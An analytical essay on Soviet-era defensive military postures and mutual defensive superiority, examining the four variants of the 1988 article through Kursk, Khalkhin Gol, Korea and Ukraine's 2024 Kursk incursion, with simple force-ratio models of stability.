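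Glantz disputes part of this account. He agrees that the offensive dominated Soviet military writing throughout the 1930s, but he thinks the fall of France in 1940 shocked the General Staff into planning for defence. The General Staff arranged its infantry in several lines, with the second up to 150 km behind the first. At the same time, it was rebuilding the army for large offensives, apparently to be ready by the summer of 1942. The armed forces grew from 2 million men in September 1939 to 5.4 million in June 1941.

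If Glantz is right, a foreign observer in those months could have seen an army building up great offensive power without knowing of its plans to defend. He expected Soviet analysts to add another variant based on the Soviet stance in 1941, but thought this would be hard while they were still arguing about what that stance had been.

A war under this variant would spread quickly because both armies would be trying to advance. It could end with the defeat of one army on either side's territory. Between nuclear powers, it could also end with the losing side deciding to use nuclear weapons.

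### Defence, then invasion

Under the Kursk variant, a country first absorbs the enemy's attack in prepared positions. Once it has worn the attacker down, it launches a decisive counteroffensive into the attacker's territory. Bellamy and Lahnstein write that the defensive phase is meant to "draw in the enemy and weaken him". At Kursk, the Soviets tried to give up as little ground as possible, so weakening the enemy mattered more than drawing him in.

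This is probably the most expensive of the four postures because it requires two kinds of army. The country needs infantry, antitank weapons, engineers and mines to hold the line, and tank armies, mobile artillery, bridging units and air support to invade. It also needs supplies for two campaigns in a row, and its officers have to train for both.

The reserves connect the two campaigns. In 1941 and 1942, according to Glantz, Soviet supreme headquarters kept between two and ten reserve armies under its direct control. It used them to set up new defensive lines, destroy enemy forces that had broken through and launch counteroffensives. A tank army that waits behind the front to close a gap can therefore lead an invasion a month later, and no inspector could tell from its equipment which job its commander intended.

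The scale of past operations also raises a problem for Central Europe. Soviet strategic defensive operations in that period covered 200 to 800 km of front, reached depths of 100 to 600 km and lasted 20 to 100 days. The deepest were unwanted retreats. But West Germany was only a few hundred kilometres wide, so even a moderately successful defence of this kind would have been fought across much of the country.

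In peacetime the posture looks less threatening than one built for an immediate counteroffensive. The opponent sees obstacles and fortifications near the border and the tank forces some distance behind them. Before the tanks could invade, they would have to drive forward, pass through their own minefields and bring up their supplies, which would give the opponent some warning. But the opponent also sees that the tank forces are large enough to invade, so it has to plan for the possibility that they will attack first.

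Kursk gives a suspicious opponent good reason to do so, since the later offensives were part of the Soviet plan from the start. Glantz considers it clear that the Soviets would have launched a major offensive in the summer of 1943 regardless, with only its form and timing undecided. According to an official Soviet account he quotes, the Germans forced the Red Army into a strategic defence in 1941, but the Red Army prepared its 1942 defence in advance and deliberately chose to defend in 1943.

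The battle that gave the model its name is an example of the second variant, because the Red Army also had tank armies and launched a counteroffensive. If it had had only trenches, minefields and antitank strong points, which a purely tactical defence would use, Kursk would belong to the fourth variant. The tank armies and the counteroffensive also make Kursk a less attractive pattern for two alliances that wanted to stop frightening each other.

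Soviet officers had been studying Kursk for a different purpose. Glantz writes that from the early 1970s they went back to Second World War operations, including Kursk, Khalkhin Gol and the Manchurian campaign of 1945, to learn how to win a war across an entire theatre. He thinks Soviet theorists later turned away from Kursk when they described their new defensiveness because the battle was offensive in character.

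A war under this variant would begin with one side's attack and, if the defence worked, end on the attacker's territory. The main objection is the article's own point about advancing across a dead zone. The Kursk variant delays but does not prevent an army's crossing into the homeland of a defeated nuclear power, which gives that power's leaders their strongest reason to use the weapons they have left.

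### Expulsion only

In the third variant, each side can defeat an invader on the ground he has invaded and mount a counteroffensive that drives him out but stops at the border. The war would end roughly where it began, and the defeated attacker would not be conquered.

This is still an offensive operation, although it takes place on home soil. The defenders have to concentrate tanks and artillery, break through positions that the invader has had time to dig, and surround his troops or push them back. The posture therefore includes tank formations, attack aircraft and headquarters that can direct several divisions at once.

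Troops who will stop at the border need fuel and ammunition for tens of kilometres of fighting, while an invading army needs enough for hundreds. They need fewer bridges, and they do not need airborne divisions to land deep in the enemy's rear or large numbers of missiles to clear a path there. Planners can also limit the size of the mobile force. Ideally, it would be strong enough to beat an invader whom the prepared defences had already weakened, but too weak to break through the fresh, fortified defences across the border. If both sides achieved this, they would have mutual defensive superiority, the goal of the 1987 article.

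It is a narrow target. Planners would have to guess how much an invader would lose on the way in, and a cautious general staff would want a margin in case the defences did badly. The other side would see that margin as a capacity to invade.

In peacetime an opponent would have to judge the posture largely by quantities, because a tank regiment trained to expel an invader looks the same as one trained to invade. The differences would lie in the number of such regiments, their distance from the border, the bridging units and fuel stocks nearby, and the exercises they held. An army that always ended its exercises at a line representing the border would give some evidence of its plans, though fairly weak evidence, since officers can rehearse one plan openly and keep another secret.

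The Kursk variant and the expulsion variant also both begin with a prepared defence followed by a counteroffensive. They differ only once the leading troops reach the border, where the expulsion variant would require a winning general to stop. Hines and Mahoney (1991), in *Defense and Counteroffensive Under the New Soviet Military Doctrine*, a RAND study based mainly on the General Staff's journal *Military Thought*, emphasise how vague Soviet theorists still were about the counteroffensive phase. Without a clear limit on the depth and aims of a counteroffensive, an outside reader could not tell which of the two variants a Soviet writer was recommending.

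The standard Soviet example is Khalkhin Gol, where Soviet and Mongolian troops destroyed a Japanese force in disputed borderland in August 1939 and went no further. The Soviets also cited the United Nations forces in the middle and later stages of the Korean War, which Glantz thinks may be the better example. He points out that the Soviet Union held back at Khalkhin Gol largely because it feared Germany, which suggests that circumstances limited the counteroffensive more than a lack of means did. In neither case had both sides built their armies to stop at a border.

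### Tactical defence only

The fourth variant removes the large counteroffensive. Bellamy and Lahnstein describe it as a highly defensive model that excludes all offensive action above the tactical level and relies on fortifications, strong points and small local counterattacks. Glantz describes two coalitions with only limited tactical capabilities, so neither can undertake an operation of strategic consequence.

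A government that has renounced large offensives may still own the tanks for them, and may change its mind. An opponent can check only Glantz's version, in which forces are unable to mount such offensives. That version also suits an article about posture better than a promise would, since posture concerns what forces can do.

The forces would be mostly infantry, engineers, artillery, and antitank and antiaircraft units, spread over a deep network of prepared positions. They would store their mines and ammunition close to where they meant to use them. Each sector would have some mobile troops to retake a lost strong point, but the forces would have no tank armies, no large airborne units and few means of moving a big force across rivers. Soldiers would train on the ground they expected to defend, and officers would practise holding it and retaking small parts of it. Higher headquarters would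 mainly shift reserves and supplies between threatened sectors.

This posture would be the easiest of the four for an opponent to recognise, because the opponent would check whether forces such as tank armies were absent and would not have to guess their purpose.

The two sides would first have to agree on what "tactical" allows. Glantz heads this variant "the dilemma of 'sufficiency'" and calls the definition of defensive adequacy amorphous. Soviet officers normally counted the division as a tactical formation. Twenty divisions along a border, each with its own tanks for local counterattacks, might look tactical individually, but under a single headquarters, with enough trucks and fuel, they could form several armies. A workable limit would have to cover the size of each unit, the total number of tanks, and the means of combining units.

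The main argument against the variant is that the defender would have no force able to drive out an attacker who had dug in. If the attacker took a strip of land 20 km deep, the defender could retake a few strong points but would have to negotiate over the rest. Such a strip would have been a serious loss for West Germany, which had towns and factories close to the border.

The reply is that both sides would have the same limits, so an attacker would have few forces able to seize such a strip. Two armies of this kind could fight over the border villages, but neither could reach the other's capital. This holds only while both sides keep to the limits. If one secretly rebuilt a tank army, the other would have given up its usual means of retaking lost ground.

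Historical precedent is of little help in judging this. Bellamy and Lahnstein write that Soviet analysts used historical analogies for every variant, but neither their list nor Glantz's includes one for the fourth. Kursk cannot serve as one, because the defence there relied on tank armies as well.

### Turning a defensive posture into an offensive one

Glantz adds a fifth model, which he notes Soviet theorists had not proposed. He names it after Manchuria, where the Soviet Union attacked the Japanese army in August 1945. Before the attack, the Soviets took less than three months to increase their force there from 40 divisions to about 100. They turned a defensive force into an offensive one through deception and a massive secret movement of troops. They had done something similar on a smaller scale at Khalkhin Gol, where they secretly raised their strength from 35,000 to 57,000 men.

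The Manchurian case shows that, under any of the variants, an opponent needs to know how quickly a force could be rearranged as well as how it is arranged in peacetime. An inspector who visited the Soviet Far East in the spring of 1945 could have accurately reported that the forces there were in no position to launch a major offensive, but the report would have been worthless by August, when they launched one.

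Manchuria is in some ways an extreme case. The Soviet Union was already at war, and the defeat of Germany had freed large numbers of experienced troops. Moving sixty divisions in peacetime, past satellites and foreign inspectors, would have been much harder in 1988. But the case shows that limiting a country's forces in one region is of little use if the country keeps large tank forces elsewhere. The Jaruzelski Plan of May 1987 covered only Central Europe. Under a similar plan, the Soviet Union could have adopted a purely tactical defence in East Germany and Poland while keeping tank armies on its own territory, some days away by rail. To make the fourth variant effective, the two alliances would have had to limit those armies too.

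### Options or stages

The two summaries present the variants as alternatives, although their order, from most to least offensive, can make them look like steps in a programme. Glantz calls them "competing variations" on the conduct of strategic operations, and Bellamy and Lahnstein refer to the third as an option. Neither summary gives a timetable or suggests that an alliance must pass through one variant to reach the next. Two governments could in principle agree to go directly from the immediate counteroffensive to a purely tactical defence.

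It is reasonable to add the idea of stages to the list, because each successive variant removes something an opponent fears. Moving from an immediate counteroffensive to the Kursk variant removes the readiness to invade at once. Expulsion then removes the reach needed for a deep invasion, and a purely tactical defence removes the ability to launch a large attack. But neither summary indicates that the Soviet analysts had worked out how two armies would make these moves together.

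By 1990 the Soviet leadership seemed to prefer expulsion. Bellamy and Lahnstein saw "reliable indications" that it was the front-runner, and Glantz reports that the Soviets thought it best matched their new doctrine. It would have appealed to politicians because the government could promise that its troops would never cross a border, and to officers because the General Staff would keep tank formations and a means of recovering lost territory. Keeping both must have mattered to officers who had grown up on the history of 1941. Officers also had professional reasons to take defence seriously. Glantz traces many of the military and technical parts of the new doctrine to reassessments that began in the decade before Gorbachev.

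Kokoshin and Larionov's reasoning in 1987 suggests a stricter limit than expelling the invader. They treated the Warsaw Pact's statement of that May, which aimed to leave neither side able to mount offensive operations, as a practical commitment. A counteroffensive that destroys an invading army is an offensive operation even if it stops at the border, so a strict reading of the statement rules out the third variant and leaves only tactical defence. It is doubtful that the governments that signed the statement meant it so strictly.

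At Kursk the defence needed tank armies to survive, and at Khalkhin Gol the Soviets won by attacking. Taken alone, these battles support keeping a strong mobile reserve behind the fortifications, as in the second or third variant. The case for the fourth depends on the expectation that mutual reductions would make such a reserve unnecessary, and in 1988 no pair of alliances had tried such an arrangement.

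Glantz warned that Soviet strategists were using the history of the war to shape Western opinion. He asked whether the defensiveness of Gorbachev's programme was genuine and, if so, which model it followed. NATO could not directly answer the first question, but it could make some progress on the second by watching where the Soviet tank armies, bridging units and fuel stocks went.

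## Whether a counteroffensive can stop at the border

The third variant, expulsion only, rests on a phrase from the 1988 article. In Bellamy and Lahnstein's translation, the two sides would be "capable only of routing an invading enemy formation on the territory they are defending". Read strictly, the wording rules out an army that could advance into the enemy's country, even if it has promised not to.

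A Soviet delegate repeated the proposal at the Edinburgh Conversations, yearly informal talks among American, British and Soviet scholars and diplomats. The Soviets supported it by citing Khalkhin Gol and Korea as cases in which an army had stopped. In each case, the army may have stopped because it could go no further.

### Khalkhin Gol, 1939

In 1939 the Mongolian People's Republic, a Soviet satellite, bordered Manchukuo, the state that Japan had set up in Manchuria. Both claimed a strip of dry steppe about 25 km wide, between the river Khalkhin Gol and the village of Nomonhan to the east. Japan and Manchukuo put the border at the river, and the Mongolians and Soviets put it at Nomonhan. The dispute was more than 200 years old, and Japan had sought talks to mark the frontier since 1935, without success. According to Bellamy and Lahnstein, not even all imperial Russian atlases support the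 Soviet claim, and one from 1914 implies a border along the river.

The two sides also disagreed about who started the fighting. Soviet accounts begin with a Japanese violation of the border on 28 May. *Soviet Application of Operational Art in the Khalkhin Gol Campaign, May-August 1939*, by the American officer Manner, begins with Mongolian cavalry occupying the disputed strip earlier that month. General Komatsubara, the local Japanese commander, was tired of skirmishes and hoped a tough response would end them. According to HistoryNet, he "decided in a minute" to destroy the Mongolian force. The battle that followed lasted four months and involved more than 100,000 men.

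Zhukov, who four years later advised Stalin to defend first at Kursk, reached the front on 5 June. He proposed to hold a bridgehead on the east bank of the river and then trap the Japanese inside the territory that Mongolia claimed. Stalin agreed the next day. The Soviets therefore had their counteroffensive in mind almost a month before the Japanese crossed the river on 3 July to cut off the bridgehead. The Japanese withdrew after losing about a third of the troops who had crossed. Their crossing was the only time in the campaign that either side's ground troops definitely went over the border their own side recognised. Another Japanese attack, from 23 to 25 July, also failed.

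Zhukov then prepared his own attack behind a show of defence. The nearest Soviet railhead was about 650 km away, so trucks carried supplies on a five-day round trip, helped by the tractors that normally pulled the guns. Machines imitated the sounds of construction and tank engines until the Japanese were used to them. Soldiers piled up timber where the enemy could see it and handed out leaflets, supposedly for Soviet troops, about preparing to defend. Radio operators sent false reports in a code that the Japanese could break with a little effort. Japanese soldiers at the front sensed that something was coming, but their headquarters believed the Soviets were digging in.

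Zhukov attacked on 20 August, a Sunday, because many senior Japanese officers would be away. He had about 65,000 Soviet and Mongolian troops against 28,000 on the Japanese side. His armour attacked on both flanks, where the Japanese had placed their weakest troops, the Manchukuoan cavalry. One armoured brigade came from the north and another from the south. They followed the Soviet-claimed border closely without crossing it and met on 24 August. Mobile troops then turned outwards to block any rescue while the infantry destroyed the forces inside the ring. The Japanese divisional commander escaped with about 400 men.

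Soviet planes bombed Japanese reserves well beyond the border that Moscow claimed, and Japanese planes raided air bases deep in Mongolia. On the ground, Soviet tanks may also have crossed the border when they destroyed Japanese supply depots near Lake Uzur Nur. The *Soviet Military Encyclopedia* omits the Soviet bombing beyond the border, which would have undermined the battle's use as an example of a counteroffensive that stopped there.

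Bellamy and Lahnstein conclude that Khalkhin Gol was, in operational terms, "in no way a defensive battle". They accept that the Soviet government had a defensive aim at the highest level, to avoid a war on two fronts. But Zhukov never considered just pushing the Japanese back, because they could have returned. The Soviet Academy of Sciences' book on the battle calls it the "August offensive operation".

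This verdict is fair, but it does not rule out Khalkhin Gol as an example of the third variant, which always included an attack on the invader. The unsettled border is a bigger problem. The Soviets stopped at a line the other side did not accept, and used the battle to impose it. Where two governments disagree about the border, each can expel an "invader" from land the other considers its own. The line between East and West Germany was much clearer, but Bellamy and Lahnstein, writing as the Eastern bloc broke up, warned that other European borders were not settled. In February 1990 Chancellor Helmut Kohl had declined, on constitutional grounds, to fully renounce German claims beyond the Polish border.

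Several things kept the Soviets from going further. Glantz emphasises their fear of Germany, which had eased with the Nazi-Soviet pact of 23 August, but the invasion of Poland was only days away. Moscow also bypassed the regional command to control Zhukov's force, so no regional commander could widen the war on his own initiative. Distance probably mattered too, because a corps supplied by truck from a railhead 650 km away could have pursued the Japanese for some way but could hardly have conquered Manchuria.

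Japanese restraint was just as important. Tokyo had concluded that it could not win a full war against the Soviet Union alone. The Kwantung Army, Japan's army in Manchuria, disagreed and was preparing a counteroffensive with three fresh divisions. On 3 September it received an imperial order to settle the incident, and the two governments signed a ceasefire on 15 September. If the Kwantung Army had attacked again, the Soviets would have had a strong military reason to strike its bases across the border. They did invade Manchuria six years later, after Germany surrendered, partly from the same Mongolian territory.

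### Korea, 1950 to 1953

The Korean War includes both outcomes. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950 across the 38th parallel, which had divided the country since 1945. The United Nations Security Council asked member states to help repel the attack. By August the defenders held only the south-eastern corner of the peninsula. On 15 September General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander of the United Nations forces, landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean front. The landing cut the invading army's supply lines, and the army fell apart within two weeks.

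A force built and commanded for the third variant would have stopped at the parallel. South Korean troops crossed it on 1 October, and American troops followed about a week later, after the UN General Assembly had endorsed the aim of a unified Korea. The US government had approved the advance on condition that China and the Soviet Union showed no sign of entering the war. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would fight if American troops crossed, but American officials thought he was bluffing. Chinese forces entered Korea later that month. They attacked in great strength in late November and took Seoul in early January 1951.

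The UN forces expelled the North Korean army from the South by landing behind it, cutting its supply routes and pursuing its remnants. They then advanced into the North with the same capabilities, and needed no new equipment to march on Pyongyang. Their success also made the advance look easy, since almost no North Korean army was left to stop it.

Commanders who win such battles may be poorly suited to stopping. *Counterblitz* (Frandsen, 1990), a US Army study of four famous counteroffensives, including Inchon, concludes that a bold counteroffensive is the most decisive kind, and that it takes a commander determined enough to overcome "political and organizational resistance on his own side". MacArthur showed this determination when he pushed the Inchon landing through despite his superiors' doubts. In April 1951 President Harry Truman dismissed him for publicly opposing Washington's limits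 on the war.

The UN forces retook Seoul in March 1951 and defeated two large Chinese offensives in April and May. They then advanced to a line mostly a little north of the parallel, and this time they stopped. Armistice talks began in July. Many men still died fighting over individual hills, but the front moved very little before the armistice two years later.

The UN army of June 1951 was larger than the one that had crossed the parallel in October 1950, so a shortage of troops does not explain why it stopped. It now faced a large Chinese army that was digging in, and another march north would have brought far heavier losses. The Truman administration also feared a wider war with China and the Soviet Union while Western Europe was weakly defended, and it had given up on unifying Korea by force. General James Van Fleet, who commanded the ground troops, later argued that he could have won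 a decisive victory that summer. Even if he was right, he would then have had to hold a long front near the Chinese border, which MacArthur had failed to do.

In Korea, as at Khalkhin Gol, aircraft flew beyond the line where the army stopped. American bombers attacked North Korea until the end of the war, although Washington kept them from bombing bases in China.

The Soviets cited only the middle and later stages of the Korean War, leaving out the autumn of 1950, when the same UN coalition drove the invader out and continued almost to China. The coalition stopped only after that advance had led to a disaster.

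### Ukraine's entry into Kursk, 2024

Ukraine first did roughly what the third variant prescribes. In September 2022 its army drove Russian troops out of most of the Kharkiv region and reached the Russian border in several places, but did not invade. In May 2024 Russia attacked again across the same stretch of border. Stopping had left the Russians a safe area in which to rebuild and choose when to attack next, a disadvantage that neither of the Soviet examples shows.

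On 6 August 2024 several thousand Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and soon held the town of Sudzha. President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 18 August that the operation was meant to create a buffer zone on Russian soil. In September General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, said it was also meant to forestall a Russian attack from the area, draw Russian troops away from other fronts and take prisoners to exchange. Zelensky said Ukraine did not want to keep Russian land.

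By late August Syrskyi claimed control of almost 1,300 square kilometres and 100 settlements. The advance stopped about 30 km from the border. Russia then brought in tens of thousands of troops and, from the autumn, more than 10,000 North Koreans. In February 2025 Zelensky offered to exchange the land Ukraine still held for occupied Ukrainian territory, but the Kremlin refused. Russian troops retook Sudzha in March. In April Moscow announced that it had recovered the whole region. Ukraine denied this, but by then its forces held only small areas near the border.

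The operation fell well short of its aims. Ukraine exchanged prisoners, including Russian conscripts captured in the first days. But Russia continued to advance in the Donetsk region during the operation, and in 2025 its troops crossed into Ukraine's Sumy region, which the buffer zone was supposed to protect.

Ukraine crossed into Russia while Russian forces still occupied almost a fifth of Ukraine. It could not break the strong Russian lines in the south and east, so it attacked instead where the Russian border was thinly held.

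Fear of a wider war restrained Ukraine's allies more than it restrained Ukraine. They had long limited the use of their weapons inside Russia, and Kyiv did not tell them about the operation beforehand. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which counts somewhat against Kokoshin and Larionov's warning about advancing into a nuclear power's territory, but the evidence is weak because the Ukrainian force never threatened Moscow or the survival of the Russian state. North Korea did widen the war by sending troops, which it justified by its mutual defence treaty with Russia.

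Kursk is also the only one of these cases in which the attacker clearly stopped because it lacked the means to go further, and it stopped after crossing the border. A few brigades could cross a weakly guarded frontier, but they could not advance far beyond it or hold what they had taken.

### Whether limits on forces can do the work

No army in these wars stopped at the border because its government had built it to be unable to cross. Sceptics could add that Soviet military leaders did not want such an army. Defence Minister Yazov wrote in 1987 that it was "impossible to destroy an aggressor by defense alone" and that Soviet forces must be able to follow their defence with a decisive offensive. Kipp answered that this could not reassure NATO while the Soviets had many more conventional forces.

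Kipp calls the third step of the 1988 scheme a "counter-stroke" to distinguish it from the larger counteroffensive of the second, but it is the same kind of operation. Frandsen finds that a successful counteroffensive needs reserves, control of the air, deception, a bold commander, a thrust across the enemy's supply routes, and an attacker who has run out of momentum. An invading army would also want all but the last of these.

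An agreement would have to cover all the tanks in the region, including those assigned to hold ground, and not just the forces that a side labels as reserves. Frandsen argues that the defender should form its reserves from troops who have already fought in the defence, and Manstein's counterattack of February and March 1943 shows how quickly this can happen. Manstein began with no operational reserve. He shortened his front, took tank divisions out of the line and gathered them into a striking force under the 4th Panzer Army. Supported by about 1,000 air sorties a day, this force and its neighbours shattered the overextended Soviet armies and recaptured Kharkov within a month.

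The best reply to the sceptics is that troops able to expel an invader may still be unable to invade successfully. Suppose each of two alliances keeps ten tank divisions behind fortified infantry. One invades with all ten, and the prepared defences destroy five. The defender can then send its ten fresh divisions against five tired ones that have had little time to dig in. If the defender had attacked first, its ten divisions would have met intact fortifications backed by ten fresh divisions, and would probably have failed.

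The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the defences. If the defences destroyed two divisions instead of five, the invader would have eight left and might keep the territory he had taken. Both alliances would also have to obey the limit. At Khalkhin Gol the Soviets had more than twice as many troops as the Japanese, a force Zhukov could not have gathered under equal limits without breaking the agreement. Aircraft and missiles would need separate limits, because they can strike across the border even if ground troops do not cross it.

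The reply does not fully meet the standard of 1988. If the defender loses three divisions driving the invader out, it still has seven at the border, facing fortifications with no tank divisions behind them. Those seven might well break through. Limits on forces can make a first attack unpromising, but they cannot guarantee that the winner of a defensive battle will be unable to continue across the border.

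This weakness mainly endangers the side that attacked and lost, so a government that never invades has little to fear from it. It may even discourage aggression, since a failed invasion would leave the attacker's own country open to a counteroffensive. Between nuclear powers, both sides are in danger because the loser would still have its nuclear weapons. The winner would have to choose to stop, as the UN forces did in Korea in 1951, even when advancing looked as easy as it did in October 1950.

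## When two defensive postures are stable, and how to move between variants

Whatever the winner of a defensive battle does at the border, a defensive posture is mainly meant to keep the battle from starting. For that, neither side can have good reason to expect an attack to succeed. Let D stand for a side's strength in defence and O for its strength in attack. Two sides, A and B, are then both secure when

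D(A) > O(B) and D(B) > O(A)

Two states have mutual defensive superiority when each side's defence is stronger than the other side's attack. Both conditions can hold at once because neither compares the two armies as a whole. In *Common Security and Non-Offensive Defence as Guidelines for Defence Planning*, the Danish peace researcher Møller (1996) argues that two hostile states in this position would almost escape the security dilemma.

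The idea is hard to credit to one person because it came from a small circle of Eastern and Western researchers. Anders Boserup of the University of Copenhagen argued for it in an American journal in September 1988. According to Science for Peace, his main point was that stability has little to do with parity. That June, the month the four variants appeared, he had attended a workshop in Geneva along with a colonel from the Soviet General Staff. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1988), the scientists' association that organised the workshop, called the goal "mutual defence dominance" and warned that equal numbers alone would not achieve it. Boserup and the British economist Robert Neild later edited *The Foundations of Defensive Defence* (1990), which includes a chapter by Boserup on mutual defensive superiority and an English version of Kokoshin and Larionov's article on the variants.

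Møller objects that parity gives a defender both too little, since a surprise attack can overwhelm an army of equal size, and too much, since a well-prepared defender can manage with a smaller one. Biddle (1989), in *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*, a survey for an American defence research institute, repeats a comparison by the German analyst Albrecht von Müller: two cowboys in a showdown are perfectly equal, yet each has a strong reason to shoot first.

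Parity is also hard to recognise. Governments tend to compare their own standing forces with everything the opponent could mobilise, so each may believe it is behind. Leonard Sullivan, in a paper in GAO's *NATO-Warsaw Pact Conventional Force Balance* (1988), distinguishes side-by-side comparisons, such as tanks against tanks, from face-to-face ones, such as tanks against the weapons that have to stop them. Assessing mutual defensive superiority requires face-to-face comparisons, which are harder to make.

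### Two armies of thirty divisions

A simplified example shows why the mix of fixed and mobile forces matters. Two armies of 30 divisions face each other across a front of ten sectors. In each army, some divisions hold fixed positions, spread evenly along the front, and the rest are mobile. Suppose that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength in a sector to break through, and that a surprise attack comes before any of the defender's mobile divisions can arrive.

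If each army has 10 mobile divisions, it spreads the other 20 evenly, two in each sector. The attacker secretly gathers all its mobile divisions in one sector, so that 12 divisions attack 2 and easily break through. If each army has only 3 mobile divisions, it spreads the other 27 evenly, an average of 2.7 in each sector. The attacker can then gather only 5.7 divisions against 2.7, a ratio of about 2.1 to 1, and the line holds.

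| Mobile divisions in each army | Fixed divisions per sector | Surprise attack on one sector | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 12 against 2 | 6:1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 against 2.5 | 3:1 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 5.7 against 2.7 | 2.1:1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.8 against 2.8 | 1.7:1 |

The armies are equal in every row, but only the last two rows give mutual defensive superiority. With 10 mobile divisions each, whichever army attacks first breaks through, so the two are in the position of von Müller's cowboys.

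The ratio depends on the share of mobile divisions and the number of sectors, not on the size of the armies. If both sides disbanded half of their mobile divisions and half of their fixed ones, an attacker could send 6 divisions against 1, which is still 6:1. An agreement that shrinks both armies without changing their mix therefore does not reduce the temptation to strike first.

The example also assumes that the fixed divisions cannot move. With 3 mobile divisions, the attacker is 2.4 divisions short of a 3:1 advantage, but it could make up the shortfall by moving one tenth of its troops in the other nine sectors. Infantry can board trucks, so a government that wanted to reassure its neighbour would have to make its fixed troops visibly hard to move, for example by giving them few vehicles and storing their ammunition in local depots.

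### The reserves a defender needs

The Soviet tank armies at Kursk showed that units able to close a breach in their own line can also open one in the enemy's. Boserup's chapter deals with this difficulty, described in its title as "the problem of mobility along an extended front".

A defender on a long front does not know where the attack will come. *The Problem of Width*, a US Army study by Betson, advises commanders to hold back their reserves until the enemy has revealed his main effort, and warns that "wide fronts are intolerant of error". A defender with 10 mobile divisions can tolerate some mistakes if he has warning. If 3 of them arrive in time, the attacker's 12 divisions face 5, a ratio of 2.4:1, and the defender still has 7 in reserve. With only 3 mobile divisions, the line can hold without any warning, but if it breaks because of fog, bad troops or a misplaced mine belt, the defender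 has little left to repair it.

So both sides are vulnerable to surprise if they keep large mobile reserves, and to their own errors if they keep small ones. The military literature gives some support to those who fear error more. According to Biddle, a recurring theme is that defence in depth combined with counterattack is strong, while shallow and passive defences invite attack.

Advocates of non-offensive defence looked for reserves that would be useful only at home. Møller belonged to a study group that proposed a "spider and web". The web was a network of fixed infantry positions covering the whole country, and the spiders were mobile units, some with tanks, that relied on the web for support. The spiders could move quickly within the web but would be nearly helpless outside it. Another approach was to leave one necessary component, such as river-crossing equipment or mobile air defence,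 out of an otherwise ordinary army.

Both designs would reduce O without reducing D much, as the condition requires. Neither is permanent, because a government can buy bridges and fuel trucks faster than it can raise tank divisions. Møller treats non-offensive defence as a matter of degree, and counts a strategy as defensive if it aims only to repel an attack and restore the earlier border. The expulsion-only variant would meet that test, as would tactical defence.

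### The dispute over the 3:1 rule

The result for 3 mobile divisions depends on the rule that an attacker needs a threefold advantage. Møller thinks there is little disagreement about the rule, and that it may even understate the defender's advantage. The controversy is about where it applies. Møller applies it only to single engagements without surprise, not to whole campaigns. The example above involves surprise, so 3:1 may overstate the defender's advantage there.

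Biddle shows how much depends on the assumption. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for two forces that fire at each other until one is destroyed. In these equations, a force's fighting power is the effectiveness of each shooter multiplied by the square of the number of shooters. Numbers therefore matter more than quality, and concentrating one's forces gives a disproportionate advantage. If each defending shooter is three times as effective as each attacking shooter, the attacking force still wins when it outnumbers the defending force by more than about 1.7:1, the square root of three. The defending force could hold against odds of up to 3:1 only if each of its shooters were nine times as effective.

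By the 1.7:1 standard, the line in the example falls. The 5.7 attacking divisions would destroy the 2.7 defending divisions and have about 3.3 left. Each army could safely keep only 2 mobile divisions, with almost no margin even then.

Lanchester's equations are a poor guide to a whole war. Biddle reports that tests against past battles have been inconclusive and that the equations leave out withdrawals, among other things. Several American analysts of the 1980s tried to improve on them. John Mearsheimer defended the 3:1 rule and Joshua Epstein criticized it in opposing articles in the spring 1989 issue of *International Security*. In Epstein's model, a defender can reduce his losses by giving ground, so the starting numbers alone do not determine the outcome. Mearsheimer stressed how quickly each side could bring reinforcements to the threatened sector. Barry Posen pointed out that an advancing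 attacker creates a bulge and needs more and more troops to guard its sides, although the defender also has to stretch his line around it.

All this makes any exact limit on mobile forces a matter of judgement. In the example, the safe number is at most 4 by one rule and 2 by the other, and a cautious general staff would assume that its own defences were weak and the enemy's were strong. The advice to limit mobile forces holds whatever the true threshold is, because a surprise attack is harder when both sides keep a smaller share of their divisions mobile.

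The fixed force also has a minimum size. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, wrote in 1989 that Western doctrine allowed a defending division to hold 40 to 60 km of front. With fewer troops, NATO would have to give ground, locate the main attack and keep a strong mobile reserve to counterattack. If the front in the example is 800 km long, roughly the length of NATO's front in Central Europe, each of the 27 fixed divisions holds about 30 km. If both armies were halved, each remaining fixed division would hold about 60 km, the most that the doctrine allowed.

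Deep cuts could therefore lead both sides to rely again on the mobile forces they were trying to give up. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* reaches a related result with simple models of ground invasion. As both sides invest more, the advantage shifts first towards the attacker and then, once the defender can cover the whole front, towards the defender. Cuts from a high level may thus favour the attacker unless they fall mainly on his means of attack.

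### When only one side has moved

So far both armies have had the same posture, as in the 1988 article. In practice one side might change before the other. Suppose A has cut its mobile force to 3 divisions and put the rest into the line, while B still has 10. B can attack with 12 divisions against 2.7, a ratio of 4.4:1, and break through. A can attack with only 5.7 divisions against B's 2, just under 3:1, and would fail.

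When A moves first, B no longer has to fear A and so has no reason to attack out of fear. Møller reports that some advocates of non-offensive defence wanted states to adopt it without waiting for their rivals, partly for this reason and partly because they thought it the most effective defence. But moving first may increase the danger of a deliberate war of conquest. If B wants A's land, it has a better chance than before of keeping what it takes, since A has few troops with which to recover it.

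To be safe from a surprise attack by B without relying on reserves, A would need more than four fixed divisions in every sector, or over 40 in total. Defensive troops are cheaper than tank divisions, so A could perhaps afford some of them with the money it saved, but it could hardly provide them all.

A small lead is much less dangerous. If A has 3 mobile divisions, B could reach only 2.8:1 with 5 but would pass 3:1 with 6. If the 3:1 rule is right, A would be safe as long as inspectors could reliably notice three extra mobile divisions before they were ready. This favors small steps, in which neither side gets more than a division or two ahead.

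Within each step, a side should strengthen its line with mines, trenches and antitank weapons before it disbands mobile divisions. If A disbanded seven mobile divisions first, it would still have two divisions in each sector but only three in reserve, and B could attack at 6:1.

Moving from an immediate counteroffensive to the Kursk variant, with the tanks pulled back from the border, creates its own danger. In a crisis, a frightened government would want to bring its tanks forward again to support its defences, and the other side could easily mistake this for the start of an invasion. Contrary to what most plans proposed, Møller concludes that the units most useful for attack may sometimes be safer close to their fighting positions, while the purely defensive ones can wait in the rear.

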